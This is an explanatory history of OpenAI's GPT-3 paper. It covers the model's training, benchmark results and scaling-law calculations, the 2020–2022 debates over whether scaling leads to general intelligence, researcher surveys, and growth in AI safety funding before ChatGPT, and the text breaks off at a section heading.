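# GPT-3 in 2020 and the muted institutional response before ChatGPT

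## What was GPT-3, and what did the AI safety field look like in 2020?

GPT-3 is a computer program that continues text. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company, published a paper about it on 28 May 2020. Given a few examples of a task, such as translating a sentence or adding two numbers, GPT-3 could often do the task without being trained specifically for it. A small group of researchers took this as evidence that AI would keep improving as companies built larger models. Many of them shortened their timelines, meaning their estimates of when AI will match or exceed people at most work. Some worked in AI safety, the effort to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, a separate field from work on bias, privacy or jobs. By most accounts, donors, companies, newspapers and governments changed course far less over the next two and a half years, until OpenAI released the chatbot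 ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

### How OpenAI trained the model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Tokens are short words or fragments of longer ones, averaging about 0.7 words each. After "The cat sat on the", a model might put 30 percent on "mat" and 10 percent on "floor". To write, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes the probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions, using adjustable numbers called parameters. These start out random. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a real text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more likely.

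*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 60 percent of the text the model saw in training. The researchers cut the Common Crawl data from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, partly by keeping pages that resembled better-edited writing. They then added two collections of books, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and English Wikipedia, which made up 3 percent of the training text. Microsoft provided the computing cluster.

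Very little of the method was new. GPT-3 and its predecessor, GPT-2, are both Transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and Brown and colleagues changed only details of the GPT-2 design. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, according to the workshop report *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), so GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, starting at 125 million parameters, on the same number of tokens to see what size alone contributed. This is why people read the paper as evidence about future models as well as a description of GPT-3.

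### What the tests found

In 2019, a researcher who wanted a language model to answer trivia questions would normally fine-tune it, which means training it further on thousands of questions and answers. Brown and colleagues left the model's parameters unchanged and put the task in the prompt, the text that the model continues. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, and a one-shot prompt added one worked example. In few-shot learning, the prompt included as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100, and the model did the new task without further training. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) groups all three under "in-context learning", or prompting.

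The table gives the percentage of correct answers on six of the tests, with the best result that any earlier system had reached.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
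| Natural Questions (detailed factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| Winogrande (resolving an ambiguous reference) | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| RACE-h (high-school English exams) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

Examples helped a lot where the form of the answer was unclear. A LAMBADA passage doesn't indicate that the answer is exactly one word, but several examples make that clear (a single example seems to have lowered accuracy). On most tests, systems trained for the specific task still scored higher. On SuperGLUE, a standard set of eight language tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8, against 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. But it beat the 69.0 of BERT-Large, a well-known Google model from 2018, using 32 examples per task, while BERT-Large had trained on about 125,000 in all. Few-shot scores also rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*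 (2021), Stanford's yearly survey of the field, described few-shot learning as mostly absent in GPT-2.

GPT-3's most striking results were in arithmetic, because it was trained only to predict text and had no built-in calculator. Brown and colleagues tested it on 2,000 random problems of each kind and counted only exact answers as correct. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 100 percent of two-digit additions right, along with 80.2 percent of three-digit additions and 94.2 percent of three-digit subtractions. Accuracy fell to about 25 percent with four digits and about 10 percent with five. Memorization does not explain the three-digit scores, because a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, as one would expect if the model had learned part of the procedure. The next-largest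 model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit problems only half the time and anything harder less than 10 percent of the time.

The test that worried people outside the field measured whether readers could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. The researchers showed the model three real articles as examples, then gave it the title and subtitle of another and had it write the text. Groups of about 80 Americans judged whether a person or a machine had written each of 25 short articles, roughly half of them real. They were right 86 percent of the time when the machine-written articles came from a deliberately bad model, 76 percent when they came from the smallest GPT-3, and 52 percent when they came from the full one. Guessing would give 50 percent. A smaller experiment with articles of about 500 words also came out at 52 percent. The participants were ordinary internet users reading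 brief articles, and the paper notes that automatic detectors may do better than people.

GPT-3 scored near chance on some tasks. When asked whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4 percent, where guessing gives 50. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, it scored 37, 34 and 40 percent on the three rounds, where guessing gives about 33. It could almost never reverse the spelling of a word. Brown and colleagues suspected that it did poorly on comparison tasks because it processes text in one direction only and cannot go back over a passage. They also reported informally that it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

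Some of the test questions behind GPT-3's good scores had leaked into its training data, because a bug in the filter left them in and retraining would have cost too much. The researchers rescored the model on questions with no overlap and found little change on most tests, though they flagged two as suspect. A harder question is whether examples in a prompt teach the model a new task or only help it recognise one from its training. Brown and colleagues left this open but thought the answer probably varies by task. They reasoned that translation must be learned in training, while unscrambling invented letter strings looks more like learning from the prompt. In their list of limitations, they also predicted that text prediction alone would probably run into limits and need help from other methods, such as learning from human judgements.

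### The scaling law, worked through

OpenAI had some reason to expect that a larger model would work. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their prediction error. The error fell smoothly as model size, data and computing power grew, in measured patterns called scaling laws. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Given enough data, each doubling of the parameters cut the error by about 5 percent.

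The loss measures a model's error in predicting text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over a test text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero. The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with logarithms to base 2, and one nat equals about 1.44 bits.

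Brown and colleagues fitted this line to their own models:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

L is the loss in nats and C is the computing power used in training, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second, kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: a multiplication and an addition to make the prediction, and twice that work again to calculate the corrections. For GPT-3 this gives

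6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 operations,

which is about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Raising 3,640 to the power −0.048 gives 0.675, and multiplying by 2.57 gives a loss of about 1.73. Put differently, the model typically gave the true next token a probability of about 18 percent. The January formula of Kaplan and colleagues, which rested on models no larger than GPT-2, yields 1.76 for the same amount of computing. The two teams tested on different text, so the agreement is partly luck, but the trend had clearly survived a hundredfold jump in size.

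Using a thousand times more computing multiplies the loss by 1,000^(−0.048), or 0.72, which lowers it to about 1.24 and raises the typical probability on the right token to about 29 percent. Because the exponent is so small, each tenfold increase in computing reduces the loss by only 10 percent.

The extrapolation to 1.24 is probably too optimistic, because a pure power law falls towards zero and no model can predict human writing perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the curve must eventually flatten, and Brown and colleagues thought they might already see a slight bend. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) sets out a revised formula, from Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, that adds a fixed floor for the unpredictability of the text itself.

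The law's bigger limitation is that it predicts loss but doesn't predict skills. By the formula, the 13-billion-parameter model has a loss of about 1.97, so the step up to GPT-3 lowered the loss by only 12 percent. Over the same step, accuracy on three-digit addition rose from under 10 percent to 80 percent. Nobody could have predicted that improvement from the curve, or what skills a loss of 1.24 would bring.

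GPT-3's validation loss was about a quarter lower than the estimate for GPT-2, not half as the independent writer Gwern Branwen claimed in a widely read essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The essay credited GPT-3's gains to "halving the validation loss" and asked what would emerge from halving it again. The January formula gives a model of GPT-2's size a loss of about 2.30 nats, compared with 1.73 for GPT-3. Branwen most likely compared a figure in bits with one in nats, since 2.30 nats is 3.32 bits, and 1.73 is very nearly half of 3.32. The estimate for GPT-2 is approximate because the training data differed, but no plausible adjustment would turn the reduction into a halving. On the GPT-3 curve, halving the loss takes nearly two million times more computing, and GPT-3 used roughly a hundred times more than GPT-2. The new abilities are more surprising because they came from a smaller improvement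 in prediction than the essay supposed, but the next halving is also much further away.

The essay's main thesis does not depend on that figure. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that making simple neural networks much larger, with more data and computing power, is enough or nearly enough to produce general intelligence. This goes well beyond the scaling laws, because someone can accept every measurement in both OpenAI papers and still think that lower loss will never produce reasoning or planning. Many researchers in 2020 thought it never would.

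### From the paper to ChatGPT

AI researchers usually upload their models for anyone to download. OpenAI had already departed from this with GPT-2, which it released in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version, because it was concerned about misuse. Shevlane recounts in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a study of how AI researchers share risky work, that OpenAI went further with GPT-3 and kept the model on its own machines. Outsiders used it through an API, an interface that lets software developers send text to a model and receive its output.

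| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper |
| June 2020 | OpenAI opens the API as a private test, with a waiting list |
| September 2020 | Microsoft takes an exclusive licence to GPT-3 |
| November 2021 | OpenAI drops the waiting list for the API |
| January 2022 | OpenAI introduces InstructGPT |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public |

For about seventeen months, anyone who wanted to use GPT-3 directly through OpenAI needed the company's approval. The paper drew so little attention that *The AI Index* dates the model's unveiling to July 2020, when API users had begun to show what it could do.

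The model behind the API was also awkward to use. It continued text, so it could continue a request instead of carrying it out. When Brown and colleagues gave it the opening sentence of a news story without any examples, it often produced replies, as if the sentence were a tweet. InstructGPT addressed this with instruction tuning, which is further training, often on human ratings of answers, that makes a language model follow requests. ChatGPT applied the same approach to a later model in the GPT-3 line and offered it in a free chat window.

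### Who worked on AI safety, and who paid

AI safety in mid-2020 was a small field, spread across nonprofits, university centres and a few company teams. Its oldest organisation was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, founded in 2000, which worked mostly on the mathematical theory of how a very capable AI would behave. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronicle of the field, also lists the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (2005), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley (2016), and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington (2019), which advised on policy. OpenAI and DeepMind, its Google-owned rival in London, each had safety researchers. Much of the field's discussion took place on the websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and many participants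 had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. The field's size is usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTE), where two people working half time count as one.

Very few funders supported the field. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety in this period. It had made the subject a priority in 2016, and had given grants to OpenAI as well as to the nonprofits. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund made smaller grants, increasingly to individuals. Open Philanthropy's views alone could therefore determine whether the whole field's budget changed.

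Some AI safety researchers had helped build GPT-3. Dario Amodei, who designed and led the research, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, which helped make the subject respectable among engineers. Paul Christiano, then a leading safety researcher at OpenAI, appears in the GPT-3 paper's acknowledgements for early discussions of scaling. The paper's section on broader impacts covers fraud, disinformation, stereotypes about gender, race and religion, and the electricity used in training, but not catastrophic risk.

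## Why did GPT-3 persuade some researchers and not most?

The people who argued about GPT-3 in 2020 disagreed about what a model a hundred or a thousand times larger could do. They had read the same paper, and few disputed its numbers. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* made the best-known case that new abilities would keep appearing as models grew. Some readers saw only a small, expensive improvement to an old method. Others thought that a program trained only on text could never know what the text was about.

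### Why Branwen expected more from larger models

Before GPT-3, companies had built language models of up to 17 billion parameters. The results made Branwen suspect that making models larger was starting to bring smaller improvements, and that nobody could justify going much past 100 billion. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and prediction error was still falling with size at about the same rate as it had among smaller models.

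Few-shot learning impressed Branwen more than the curve did, because nobody had designed it in and it emerged as the model got larger. It also came from a crude system. The design dated from early 2018, the model was trained without images or audio, and its training data would fit on a laptop. A successor could improve on all of these.

Training GPT-3 cost little by the standards of other science. Branwen estimated the cost at about $5 million, a little over a ten-thousandth of the cost of the Manhattan Project, and thought that a version a hundred times larger might cost a hundredth as much as that project. GPT-3 needed only about twice as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

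Branwen explains why predicting text should lead to something like reasoning by following a model through its training and measuring its error in bits per character. An untrained model needs 8 bits to predict a character. Learning that "e" is more common than "z" brings this down to about 5, learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4, and at about 2 bits the sentences start to make sense. After that, mistakes are rare and each one adds very little to the error. In a sentence about a woman named Janelle, a model that picks "he" or "she" at random does less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always gets the pronoun right. Remembering over ten sentences that someone has died reduces the error even less. People manage about 0.7 bits per character, and Branwen thought models were still more than 0.4 bits short of that. Most of what we call understanding would lie in that gap,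 so a model that closed it would have had to learn about causes, motives and arguments.

Branwen admitted that this argument had never been convincing by itself. It shows that a perfect predictor would have to be intelligent, but not how much text and computing power that would take, which could have been more than the world has. GPT-3 suggested that the amounts were attainable. But as far as Branwen knew, nobody had made a quantitative prediction of when these abilities would appear, and nobody could say what the next model would learn.

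### Strong and weak scaling, and who would pay

The strong form of the scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have one design that scales, they can simply train larger and larger copies of it. More sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on varied training data. Branwen attributed this belief to Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI. Branwen thought DeepMind believed only a weak form, in which general intelligence would need many separate algorithms, each doing the work of one module of a mammal's brain. An algorithm might improve with scale once found, but finding and tuning them all would probably take another decade or two. Branwen was judging from the outside, largely by the kind of research DeepMind published.

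A researcher who held the weak form could accept everything in the GPT-3 paper without changing their approach. They could conclude that language scales well and keep searching for the other modules. Branwen therefore thought it "unlikely that many entities will modify their research philosophies", let alone start an arms race. Rival laboratories had the money and hardware but lacked conviction. By 26 October 2020, five months after the paper, Branwen could find no new model of the same basic kind with more than 17 billion parameters, the size Microsoft had reached before GPT-3.

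On LessWrong that summer, one contributor expected Google, Facebook and similar companies to have projects a hundred times the size of GPT-3 within months. The contributor argued that the world might be in an "overhang", meaning that people could already build a far more powerful system but had not realised it. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in computing and $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and as much again on capital investment, so any of them could afford to spend $1 billion on a model a hundred times larger. The contributor found no obstacle that was clearly insurmountable. A thousandfold scale-up would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, which the world's 130 million books alone could supply, though connecting hundreds of thousands of processors might be harder.

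Branwen agreed in the discussion that the companies could do it, but wrote that they would not because Google and DeepMind did not believe in scaling as OpenAI did. Nine months later the contributor called the original post "shrill" and conceded that persuading the people with the budgets was much harder than it had looked. The contributor also knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety, even in circles where one would expect it. The budgets existed, so the post was wrong mainly about how many people GPT-3 would convince.

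### What the benchmark curves implied

Most of this debate rested on guesses about how performance would grow. Lukas Finnveden tried to calculate it in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), using the scores of all eight models in the GPT-3 paper. Finnveden sorted the tests into 11 categories, rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as 0 and the best possible result as 1, and plotted them against each model's prediction error. A scaling law then gave the computing power needed to reach each level of error.

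The forecast beyond GPT-3 depends on which curve one fits to eight data points. With a straight line, scores keep rising at the same pace. Finnveden thought an S-shaped curve, which flattens as scores near the ceiling, was a more sensible middle guess, though more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

Scores in most categories had risen at similar rates, and GPT-3 did about as well as the trend from smaller models predicted. Arithmetic and unscrambling words were exceptions, because the small models could hardly do them and the largest suddenly could. Finnveden suspected that these were narrow tasks that become easy once a model finds a trick.

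Finnveden thought near-perfect scores on every benchmark would take at least a thousand times more computing than GPT-3 had used, at a cost of about $1 billion in 2020 prices. A larger GPT-3 would more likely than not reach those scores with 100,000 to a million times more computing, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better algorithms and cheaper chips could reduce the larger cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within ten years. A model that good should be able to automate customer service, routine office work and some research assistance, but probably not most of the economy.

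Someone could therefore accept the whole trend and still feel fairly calm about the 2020s. The calculation also depends on the tests measuring something worthwhile, and several doubters thought they did not.

### "Just a bigger GPT-2"

The most detailed early criticism came from an admirer of language models. nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who had written a lot about GPT-2 and ran a chatbot based on it, responded within days with a post titled *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. The blogger argued that GPT-2 had been a real advance because people learned from it that simply enlarging a Transformer works. By 2020, in the blogger's view, everyone in the field knew this, and GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2".

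The blogger also doubted that few-shot learning was really learning. If a model learns from the examples in its prompt, more examples should keep helping, but in one of the paper's main charts the first example raised the score and the rest added little. Arithmetic seemed a particularly bad demonstration. Brown and colleagues had given the model 50 solved problems before each question, and nostalgebraist questioned what the fiftieth could add to the first 49. A model that has learned addition from its training text doesn't need examples, except perhaps one or two to show that the user wants addition. The blogger would rather have read more about an experiment that the paper treated as minor, in which GPT-3 was given the definition of an invented word, such as "farduddle" for jumping up and down very fast, and had to use it in a sentence. It succeeded in all six attempts.

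Commenters replied that the post missed the point, because GPT-3 confirmed the GPT-2 paper's prediction that a larger version would be more capable and more general. nostalgebraist answered that the rising average in the GPT-3 paper hid large differences between tasks. On most of the reading-comprehension tests, and on comparing the meanings of words, scores had nearly levelled off well below those of systems built for those tasks. nostalgebraist added that, for practical work, a few days spent preparing training examples would still give better results than the best prompt.

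The same blogger, signing as nost (2021), later challenged the enthusiasts' argument directly in the draft *larger language models may disappoint you*. Nost accepts that more computing and data will keep lowering a model's prediction error, and even that a model which had learned every pattern in human writing would have a large share of all human abilities, but questions how quickly this would happen. The argument matters in the near term only if each affordable increase in scale makes models noticeably smarter, and the evidence for this was little more than an impression that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2.

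Prompting could not settle the matter, because a prompt tests two abilities at once: working out which task the user wants, and doing it. Larger models get better at both. Another pseudonymous researcher, janus, had studied GPT-3's translations from French and found that when it failed without examples, it had often produced a blank line or more French instead of attempting a translation. When the instruction was clear enough, adding examples did not improve the results. Training a model on the task itself is a fairer test, because it draws out whatever relevant ability the model has. BERT-Large, tested in this way, did about as well on most tasks as GPT-3 did from prompts, with one five-hundredth of the parameters. This meant either that GPT-3 was far more capable than its scores showed or that its extra size had added very little.

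The blogger wrote this in July 2021 and had taken some of it back before posting it that November. The draft describes skills as growing gradually with model size, except for arithmetic, the only exception known at the time. By November the blogger had learned of early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which some other skills also appeared suddenly at about 100 billion parameters. Those results weaken the case that larger models would only do the same things more reliably.

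The blogger nost made an unusually clear forecast that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would take over routine work with text and go longer without lapsing into nonsense, but stay weak at abstract reasoning. By then nost had read tens of thousands of samples, and thought the lapses were getting rarer but no less absurd. In one GPT-3 sample, a plot summary of a Harry Potter film, Bellatrix kills Dumbledore, who then turns up alive in the hospital wing.

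### Could a model learn meaning from text?

Other critics thought that scale was irrelevant. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review, Marcus and Davis (2020) asked whether GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence. They answered that it had "only the dimmest sense" of what its words mean, and no sense of how they relate to the world. As part of their evidence, they gave the model the start of an everyday scene, such as a small dinner party, and let it continue. Stephen Downes replied on his blog that these were mistakes in language that happened to produce factual errors, and that ten times more data might fix them.

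Examples of this kind went out of date quickly. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3*, a 2022 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes how GPT-3 handled meaningless correlations involving Donald Trump's tweets. At first the model made up explanations, including one involving the prices of corn and krill. When the writer tried again, the model replied every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. As the title suggests, one suspicion was that OpenAI had been fixing embarrassing answers by hand. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had introduced two months earlier, seems a likelier explanation, but outsiders couldn't check.

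The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in a 2020 paper that a language model learns the form of language but never has access to the meaning, an objection that better answers from a model could not meet. They compared the model to a very intelligent octopus that observes messages between people and learns to reproduce the patterns fluently, but has no idea what the messages are about because it has never been on land. Bender said in an oral history of the field (Quanta Magazine, 2025) that they wrote the paper to end a string of arguments on Twitter.

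For anyone who accepts this argument, the octopus could be as fluent as GPT-3, and better scores would not show that GPT-3 understands language. Branwen's argument about the last fraction of a bit implies the opposite, since an octopus that could predict every message as well as a person would need some working model of life on land. The two sides disagree about how much of the world a system can reconstruct from text. This matters less for forecasting than both tended to assume, because a system might lack meaning in Bender's sense and still do most of the work that people do with language.

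### Was GPT-3 even a surprise?

Paul Christiano belonged to neither camp, because he expected large models to keep improving but did not think GPT-3 was much of a break with the past. In November 2021 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about whether AI would advance steadily or in sudden leaps. He said GPT-3 felt much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Another participant supported him with a chart of results on Penn Treebank, an old standard test of text prediction. GPT-3 stood out on the chart by only about one or two years of ordinary progress.

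Branwen replied that the reason people cared about GPT-3 was not its score on Penn Treebank. A forecaster can extend the trend line to predict the next model's error, but the line does not show how low the error must be before a model gains a particular skill, such as writing working programs or breaking into a computer. Nobody in 2018 had said how large a model would have to be before few-shot learning appeared, so it was too easy to say in 2021 that the result had been predictable. Trends also do not continue by themselves, as Go programs were barely improving until somebody found a new method.

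Christiano answered that forecasters usually extrapolate scores on the tasks they care about, and he offered to make predictions about benchmarks or revenue. He agreed that people had been surprised by how capable large models were, and he attributed the surprise to pessimists who had relied on weak arguments that the trend would break.

The figures support both of them. Finnveden's average over many tests changes smoothly from the smallest model to GPT-3, but accuracy on three-digit addition, as the previous section showed, jumped in a single step. In 2020, a researcher who watched averages had little reason to revise timelines, while one who watched individual skills had just seen a new one appear without warning and could not rule out more sudden gains. This probably explains much of the disagreement among people who already took large models seriously.

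### The split among language researchers

Using GPT-3 persuaded some researchers whom the paper might not have, but few could use it in 2020. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania told Quanta Magazine that he got early access and tried the model on his recent doctoral students' dissertation problems. It seemed to him that he could reproduce a student's five years of work in a month. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, tried to show with a few logic questions that GPT-3 had merely memorised things, and had to admit to his group that he couldn't. Yejin Choi found about two-thirds of its commonsense knowledge good, whereas GPT-2's had been close to useless.

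Sam Bowman, then at New York University, had been persuaded earlier. While checking the results that research teams submitted to a benchmark's public ranking, he noticed that more and more of them came from using old or simple ideas on a larger scale.

The interviewees were recalling events from five years earlier, and ChatGPT has no doubt coloured their memories. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people give for resisting, since few would invent those to flatter themselves. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas still thinks the Transformer is the wrong model of how language works, but says he had not realised that enough data could make such a model do amazing things. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student, remembers thinking that the believers in scaling were "completely crazy".

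Some of the resistance was to how OpenAI released GPT-3 and had little to do with the model's abilities. OpenAI kept the model private and charged for its use, so other scientists could not examine it or reliably repeat an experiment. Critics called research done this way "API science". Anna Rogers, of the IT University of Copenhagen, lost interest in building another benchmark because running it on GPT-3 would mean testing a company's product for free. Bowman recalls that for a while people in the field frowned on papers that were mainly about GPT-3. He adds that the industry teams behind scaling had never had much contact with academic language researchers, and that each group poorly understood what the other believed.

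The argument then turned to harm. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher at Google, asked Bender whether anyone had written about the downsides of ever larger language models. They and several colleagues then wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India thought the paper raised points the field should consider, but disliked how the whole community took sides over it, and she left Twitter because of the quarrel. By this stage, a researcher who said that scaling worked could seem to be defending OpenAI's secrecy or its disregard for the downsides, which probably made the claim harder to accept on its merits.

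### How many changed their minds

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed language researchers in May and June 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper. Respondents split almost exactly in half on whether language models understand language. When asked to guess their colleagues' answers, they greatly overestimated how many believed that scaling could solve real-world problems, and underestimated how many still thought linguistic structure was important.

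In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), Branwen called scaling "still a minority paradigm" and complained that the majority saw themselves as a powerless minority because they now met a few believers where there had been none. Branwen also recalled that most researchers found the GPT-3 paper disappointing in May 2020 and said six months later that they had seen it coming. This is a scaling partisan's recollection, but it is consistent with the mismatch that Michael and colleagues measured.

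Timeline surveys cover a wider range of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares three surveys by the research group AI Impacts, which asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019 that defined this milestone slightly differently. The table gives the year by which respondents as a group saw a 50 percent chance of machines reaching the milestone.

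| Year of survey | 50 percent chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

GPT-3 came out between the second and third of these surveys and had no visible effect on the middle date. After ChatGPT, that date moved 13 years closer in a single year. A stable middle date can hide changes in the earlier and later estimates, and in 2022 the group already gave a 10 percent chance of such machines by 2029, which was not a complacent forecast. Individual answers also varied enormously, and results from small samples can change a lot by chance. When the 2019 researchers went back to people who had answered an earlier survey, that group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. Still, if GPT-3 had changed the field's expectations as much as it changed Branwen's, some sign of it should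 appear in the 2022 date.

Professional forecasters did no better on a more specific question. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest with prizes for predicting AI progress. One question concerned MATH, a set of high-school mathematics competition problems on which the best system then scored about 7 percent. The forecasters expected about 13 percent by June 2022, but the actual score was about 50 percent. They had a year of experience with GPT-3, money at stake and a horizon of only ten months, so disputes about the meaning of intelligence can't explain why they underestimated progress by so much.

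### How the dispute looks in late 2026

AI capabilities have since risen far beyond what the doubters expected. AI systems have proved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The 2021 forecast that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning was wrong, and so was the view that few-shot learning was mostly a way to raise benchmark scores. It is still just as unclear whether any of these systems grasps meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, because their argument never depended on performance.

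The strong scaling hypothesis is harder to judge, because researchers changed their methods as well as the size of their models. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen already expected parameter counts to stop rising, since new scaling laws had shown that the largest models had seen too little text for their size. The essay also reported striking gains from letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers. More computing alone would have brought slow progress. If OpenAI had trained a larger GPT-3 with 10^26 operations, about 320 times as much computing as the original, its prediction error on the 2020 curve would have been about 24 percent lower, roughly the same improvement as from GPT-2 to GPT-3. It is hard to believe that one more step of that size, with nothing else changed, would have produced a system that proves new theorems.

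Simple networks trained on a lot of data turned out to be the right foundation, which most researchers in 2020 would have denied. But researchers also had to find much better ways of training them. Branwen had allowed for better algorithms, and Brown and colleagues had expected that text prediction would have to be combined with other methods.

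## Did safety funding and staff grow after GPT-3?

Grants for AI safety roughly doubled, from an average of $37 million a year in 2017–2019 to $76 million a year in 2020–2022, and more people worked in the field. It is hard to trace much of this growth to GPT-3. Donations had been rising since 2015, the largest funder was giving more to its other causes too, and the cryptocurrency boom of 2021 enriched several donors.

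### Grants year by year

The fullest tally of safety funding is Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, first published in 2023. McAleese adds up AI safety grants from the main funders: Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and, for 2022, the FTX Future Fund, which was financed by a cryptocurrency exchange. The totals used here leave out most academic grants, gifts from individuals and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

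Three older estimates provide a rough check. The Centre for Effective Altruism put all AI safety spending in 2017 at about $9 million. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours put effective altruist spending on AI safety at about $40 million in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020.

| Year | Grants by main funders ($ million) | With three multi-year grants spread out ($ million) | Other figures for the year ($ million) |
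|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 43.2 | 23.2 | 9 (all spending) |
| 2018 | 4.3 | 14.3 | |
| 2019 | 63.8 | 29.8 | 40 (effective altruist spending) |
| 2020 | 19.6 | 30.6 | 10–50 (all spending) |
| 2021 | 90.8 | 93.0 | |
| 2022 | 118.7 | 131.9 | 72 (Open Philanthropy, all AI grants) |
| 2023 | about 80 | about 93 | 46 (Open Philanthropy, AI safety) |

For 2023, the first column adds McAleese's separate figures for Open Philanthropy ($46 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($30 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund ($4.3 million).

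The first column counts each grant in full in the year it was awarded, even if the recipient will spend it over several years. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, which is more than two-thirds of that year's total. In 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which is 86 percent of that year's total. The $4.3 million for 2018 understates the money available that year, because OpenAI was still drawing on its 2017 grant. The second column spreads these two grants evenly over their terms, along with the $11 million that the Center for Human-Compatible AI received in 2021 for five years.

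With those grants spread out, funding is about $30 million in both 2019 and 2020, then triples in 2021. The increase could be a response to GPT-3, delayed by a year. But the column also includes the full value of other multi-year grants in the later years, and about $32 million of the 2022 total came from FTX.

Open Philanthropy was also giving more to causes unrelated to AI. Karnofsky and Berger (2022) reported in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that the foundation had recommended over $400 million in grants in 2021, after predicting over $200 million. It raised its support for charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates work in global health, from $100 million to $300 million. Its new programmes that year were in South Asian air quality, foreign aid policy and the growth of effective altruism in global health. GPT-3 cannot explain the increase in global health funding,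 so whatever caused it probably raised the foundation's AI grants as well.

### Why the databases mislead

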